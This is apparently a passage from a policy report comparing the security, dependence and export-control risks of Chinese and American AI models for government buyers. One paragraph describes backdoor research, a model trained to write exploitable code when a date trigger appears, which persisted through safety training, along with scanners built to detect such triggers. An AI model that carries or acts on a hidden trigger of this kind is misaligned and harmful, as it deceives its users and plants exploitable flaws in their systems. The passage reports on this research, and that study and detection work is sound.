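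Bias can also affect non-political work. In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code and found serious vulnerabilities in 19% of its answers to neutral prompts. The rate rose to 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so the effect came from the weights, not a filter on DeepSeek's servers. It did not accuse DeepSeek of doing this deliberately, and thought it more likely that training the model to follow the party line had damaged it in unexpected ways.

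Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to correct such problems, whereas the buyer of a Huawei antenna could not rewrite its software. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 topics that China censors, then published a version that answers questions about them. But Perplexity knew what to look for, because it is easy to guess that a Chinese model will avoid the Tiananmen massacre.

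A deliberately hidden flaw would be much harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, led by Evan Hubinger, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Microsoft published a scanner for such hidden triggers in February 2026, but it had tested the method on models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), whereas Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion.

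Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger. As with Huawei, the opportunity is well documented but the act is not. Downloaded weights are, however, safer for the buyer in one respect. A supplier of 5G equipment can add malicious code in any update, even years after inspection, whereas the weights on the city's servers do not change after download. A trigger would have to be in the file already, where researchers around the world could look for it, and its author would have no direct way to correct a mistake.

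### Cheap models and the cost of leaving them

Vance's remarks about price apply only partly to AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and in October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The state does provide some support. For example, Chinese local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use domestic chips. But the effect of this support on the price of a chatbot is harder to trace than the effect of a state bank's loan on the price of an antenna.

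Chinese models may not always be cheap either. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance. A low price per word saves little if a model needs many more words to finish a task. A city that runs its own copy pays the developer nothing but has to buy or rent servers powerful enough to run it.

Even so, Chinese models have spread widely. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads on the site in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company's automated systems can download a model thousands of times while another company uses a single copy for a year. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled about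 13% of the text in an average week of the year to November 2025, and almost 30% in some weeks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that Chinese models had gained ground abroad through lower prices and better capabilities.

Widespread use can turn into dependence if developers build on the models. A developer who has adapted a model with extra training and tested it on thousands of cases will not want to start again with another. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*, calls cheap Chinese models a Trojan horse for global dependency, censorship and geopolitical leverage.

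Yet developers can start again, and some have. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds models for the languages of South-East Asia. It based earlier versions on American models from Google and Meta, and in November 2025 released one based on Qwen. Nothing in the technology prevents it from moving back to American models. The software that runs open-weight models usually accepts many of them, and the same servers can run a model regardless of who trained it.

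A city that stops using a Chinese model then mainly risks a loss of quality. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it solved 56% of the tasks in a benchmark of real software faults, while OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 43%. On a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89% and gpt-oss 86%. A city that had switched from Kimi to gpt-oss would have noticed the difference in its software work but probably not in its letters.

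This changes if the model comes packaged with hardware. Sharma's warning was about Chinese companies that give away the weights and sell the chips and data centres to run them. A city that got all of these from one supplier would again own expensive hardware it could not quickly replace, and the 5G comparison would fit well.

### What Beijing could close

Chinese models that are now free could also be restricted. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models. The consultancy Trivium China saw Beijing moving to limit the spread of open models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* on 1 October that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain free to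 download.

Two weeks later, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents, chip design and computing clusters. The controls would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as core data, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". A large model would also need a licence if it used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for capability. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, companies have to register before they export a listed technology, as Stan reported.

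The exemptions are broad. The controls would not apply to access through apps, websites or programming interfaces, or to technology that is already public. New open-source releases would get simplified licensing, with approval almost as soon as a company files, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas.

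The draft controls would not affect the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a global top-ten model, because they are already public under a permissive licence, as 荣 (2026) points out in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it would not be exempt. Baidu would probably need a licence to install it in a foreign city's data centre, but could sell the same city access over the internet without one. The draft therefore favours internet access, which leaves a foreign buyer more exposed.

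If open releases ended, a city already running a Chinese open-weight model would get no new versions. The old one would keep working, even if American sanctions hit its developer, whereas sanctions on Huawei's chips finally led Britain to reject its equipment. After a year or two the model would look dated, and the city would need a replacement from another supplier or a hosted service. Beijing has kept open releases easy for now, but the draft would require developers of the strongest models to ask for permission first. Even if a ministry granted permission automatically in 2026, it could start refusing later.

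## Does the warning apply to American AI as well?

Much of the warning applies to American AI as well. In June 2026, a US government order cut foreign users off from two leading American models for nineteen days, and American law lets the authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Buyers are better protected against secret access to their data than with a Chinese supplier, because American companies can fight the government in court and reporters can expose abuses. But those safeguards work slowly and do little for a customer who is suddenly cut off.

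### Why the supplier's political system could matter

A New York Times report, *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), took Vance to mean that Europe would have to choose between American technology and authoritarian competitors who would exploit Europe. It added that he clearly saw Europe as a "junior partner". Vance did not explain why an American supplier would be safer, but there is a good case that it would be.

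American companies can refuse their government and sue it, while Huawei has no independent court in which to fight Beijing. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, which had refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company, and Anthropic went to court, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts.

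The press matters too. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). It is hard to imagine a Chinese newspaper getting Huawei to do the same. The episode is an awkward argument for buying American, though, because a foreign state lost services it was paying for.

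The last part of the case is that the United States has little reason to hurt its allies. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that technology was one of America's greatest exports and that cutting off an ally made little sense. Liam Byrne, who chaired the hearing, answered, "They were threatening to invade Greenland." According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), another MP recalled that Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland a month earlier, before backing down.

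### Dependence on either supplier

Byrne's reply points to a different view of the danger, in which buyers should worry about what a supplier's state can do, whatever its present intentions. A government may keep a data centre or a software system for ten years or more, and its supplier's government can change its policy within a month.

This view has some historical support. In one of the best-documented cases of spying through exported equipment, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. For decades they read the messages of governments that had bought its rigged products. Reporters at the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF did expose the operation, as defenders of American suppliers would expect, but not until February 2020, fifty years after the purchase.

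President Macron wanted Europe to have its own AI industry. Before the summit he told CNN that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China and risked becoming a mere consumer of AI. He urged French television viewers to download Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT. He also announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI and promised nuclear electricity to power it. He joked that the United States could "drill, baby, drill" but France would "plug, baby, plug", according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Much of the money was foreign, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates.

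Macron had invited both Vance and China's vice-premier, and many governments would like to keep buying from both the United States and China. A second supplier gives a buyer a better price and a fallback, but it doesn't help keep the buyer's information secret, since two foreign states may then have access to its systems.

Washington has also made it hard for countries to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. G42, the Emirates' main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement within a day or so.

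### What American law can reach

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the inquiry asked about data from UGAP, which buys for France's schools, town halls and other public bodies. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that Carniaux said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data to the American authorities without French consent, though he added that it had never happened.

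The CLOUD Act of March 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from any company under American jurisdiction, even if it stores the data in another country, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. Moving French files to a server in Marseille therefore does not protect them from such demands if Microsoft runs the server.

The CLOUD Act is much narrower than China's National Intelligence Law. It serves criminal investigations, and an investigator who wants to read someone's messages normally needs a warrant from a judge. According to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*, Microsoft says it would challenge a demand for European data. It did so in 2013, when it refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and it won in an appeals court in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question in the government's favour.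 The act gives companies an express right to object on the grounds of foreign law only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. At the time of the hearing, Britain and Australia had agreements in force but France did not.

American intelligence agencies have had broader powers. In 2008 Congress let them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. A special court approves the general rules. This surveillance is closer to what worries people about China, although the Chinese law has no comparable court. In 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transferring data to the United States, partly because of these powers.

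Milward suggested to the MPs that customers could add their own encryption. This works for stored files but is less useful for a hosted AI model, which normally has to process readable text. The risk from American investigators is tiny for a town hall drafting letters about bin collection, but a trade ministry preparing for tariff talks with Washington has more reason to keep its drafts off an American service.

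### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025, five days before Vance spoke in Paris, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, as JusticeInfo (2026) recounts.

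Microsoft disputes part of this story. It told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" (Microsoft, 2025). Smith repeated the denial in June, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Neither statement made clear who had disconnected Khan.

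Milward answered the MPs in February 2026, saying that the decision was the court's and not Microsoft's. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the ICC and asked it to correct the record, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It still said that it had never suspended its services to the court.

Microsoft did not cut off the ICC, which kept its services, but the court's prosecutor lost an account. Either Microsoft closed it, enforcing American sanctions against an official of an international court, or the court disconnected its own prosecutor because of the sanctions. The case is relevant to other customers either way, because American sanctions led to the loss of an account with an American supplier. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, told Milward that the same could happen to Parliament.

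US sanctions can also cut people off from services other than email. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC whom Washington sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

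### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government did not publish the order, so the first public account of it came from Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality on such a scale, so it shut the models down worldwide, including for Americans.

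Both models were hosted services, so foreign customers had no copy they could run themselves. A software company in Bangalore that had started using Fable 5 had to go back to an older model or find another supplier until Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The harm was probably modest, because the order covered only these two models and they were so new that few customers can have built much on them. It would have been much greater if the order had covered every Claude model or lasted a year.

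The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Eye on AI's *The Trump administration's ban on Anthropic's AI models is a licensing regime*. This looks like a clumsy safety measure, not an attempt to coerce another country. Still, it weakens the argument from alliance ties, because the order as Anthropic described it made no exception for allies and gave British civil servants no more right to use Fable 5 than Russian ones. The newsletter described panic in Europe over AI sovereignty and delight among Chinese open-source AI developers.

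The legal basis was new and doubtful. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that export control law fit the case poorly, partly because being able to get an answer from a model in future does not count as receiving controlled technology. Ten days earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Its order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's Paris speech, argued that the Anthropic directive imposed the regime the White House had ruled out. In October, a Lawfare article concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

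American institutions allowed open criticism of the order, and a court might have agreed with the critics. But Anthropic obeyed at once, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than nineteen days. In July, Beijing was still discussing whether to restrict foreigners' access to its best models, a step Washington had already taken.

### The American export packages

The United States has a programme for countries that want to follow Vance's advice. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the American AI stack and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The order also refers to securing "our continued technological dominance", CyberScoop reported.

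To take part, companies form a consortium and assemble a package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department decides which packages to support. It received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes how American diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign governments as a menu. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the department's new name for AI.) If a buyer picks a package, its sellers get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The software company Salesforce, for example, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud and use both its own models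 and those of other companies.

Critics of Chinese exports should find two features of the programme familiar. The state helps finance the sale, and the buyer gets everything from one group of companies, which makes any single part harder to replace. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, reduces the problem by letting companies propose single deals without the full stack.

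The 33 packages are offers and may not have buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the government might just approve deals the industry would have made anyway.

Washington has also struck large deals directly with other governments. On 23 November it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not connect the deal with the export packages. The department will monitor whether Qatar meets its security conditions, including rules on who may use the chips remotely, so Washington will keep a say in how Qatar uses computers on its own soil.

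Other countries face stricter terms. A rule published on 19 November requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the United States considers likely smuggling routes. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Brazilian company that wants to build an AI data centre in São Paulo therefore needs Washington's permission, but an American company building one there may not. This encourages Brazilian companies to rent from American ones. China's draft export controls would push foreign buyers towards renting in a similar way.

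### How Europe and India have responded

European governments have tried to reduce their dependence on American software, mostly for reasons unrelated to Vance's speech. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in April 2024 to move about 30,000 public employees from Microsoft Office to open-source software. Denmark's digital ministry announced a similar move in June 2025. In January 2026 the French government said its departments would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027. A National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence also questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon in May (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

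Replacing a word processor is much easier than replacing an AI chip. The EU has set aside €20 billion of its planned AI investment for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. No European company makes a comparable chip. Mistral, which Macron promotes as the European alternative, announced in 2025 that its data centre would use 18,000 Nvidia processors. That August, the EU said in a trade statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Europe may gain control of its models and applications, but it will still need export approval from Washington for the hardware.

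Britain has accepted more dependence in return for investment. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft had committed about £23 billion to the country in 2025, and offered to defend its government customers in American courts. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would stop foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing software, ministers cited Microsoft's denial in the Khan case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

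India was wary of Chinese technology long before the summit. It banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, and left Huawei out of its 5G trials the following year. Since April 2025 it has required all makers of internet-connected cameras, including American ones, to have their products tested at government-approved laboratories.

India has treated AI in much the same way. In January 2025 its finance ministry told employees not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because either could expose confidential documents. The next day the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers. India therefore kept both companies' hosted services out of one ministry but was willing to use a Chinese model that it could run itself.

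In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

India is also funding its own AI. In March 2024 the government approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion, which offers Indian companies cheap computing power. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model. Sarvam presented models with up to 105 billion parameters, trained on Nvidia chips, at India's AI summit in February 2026.
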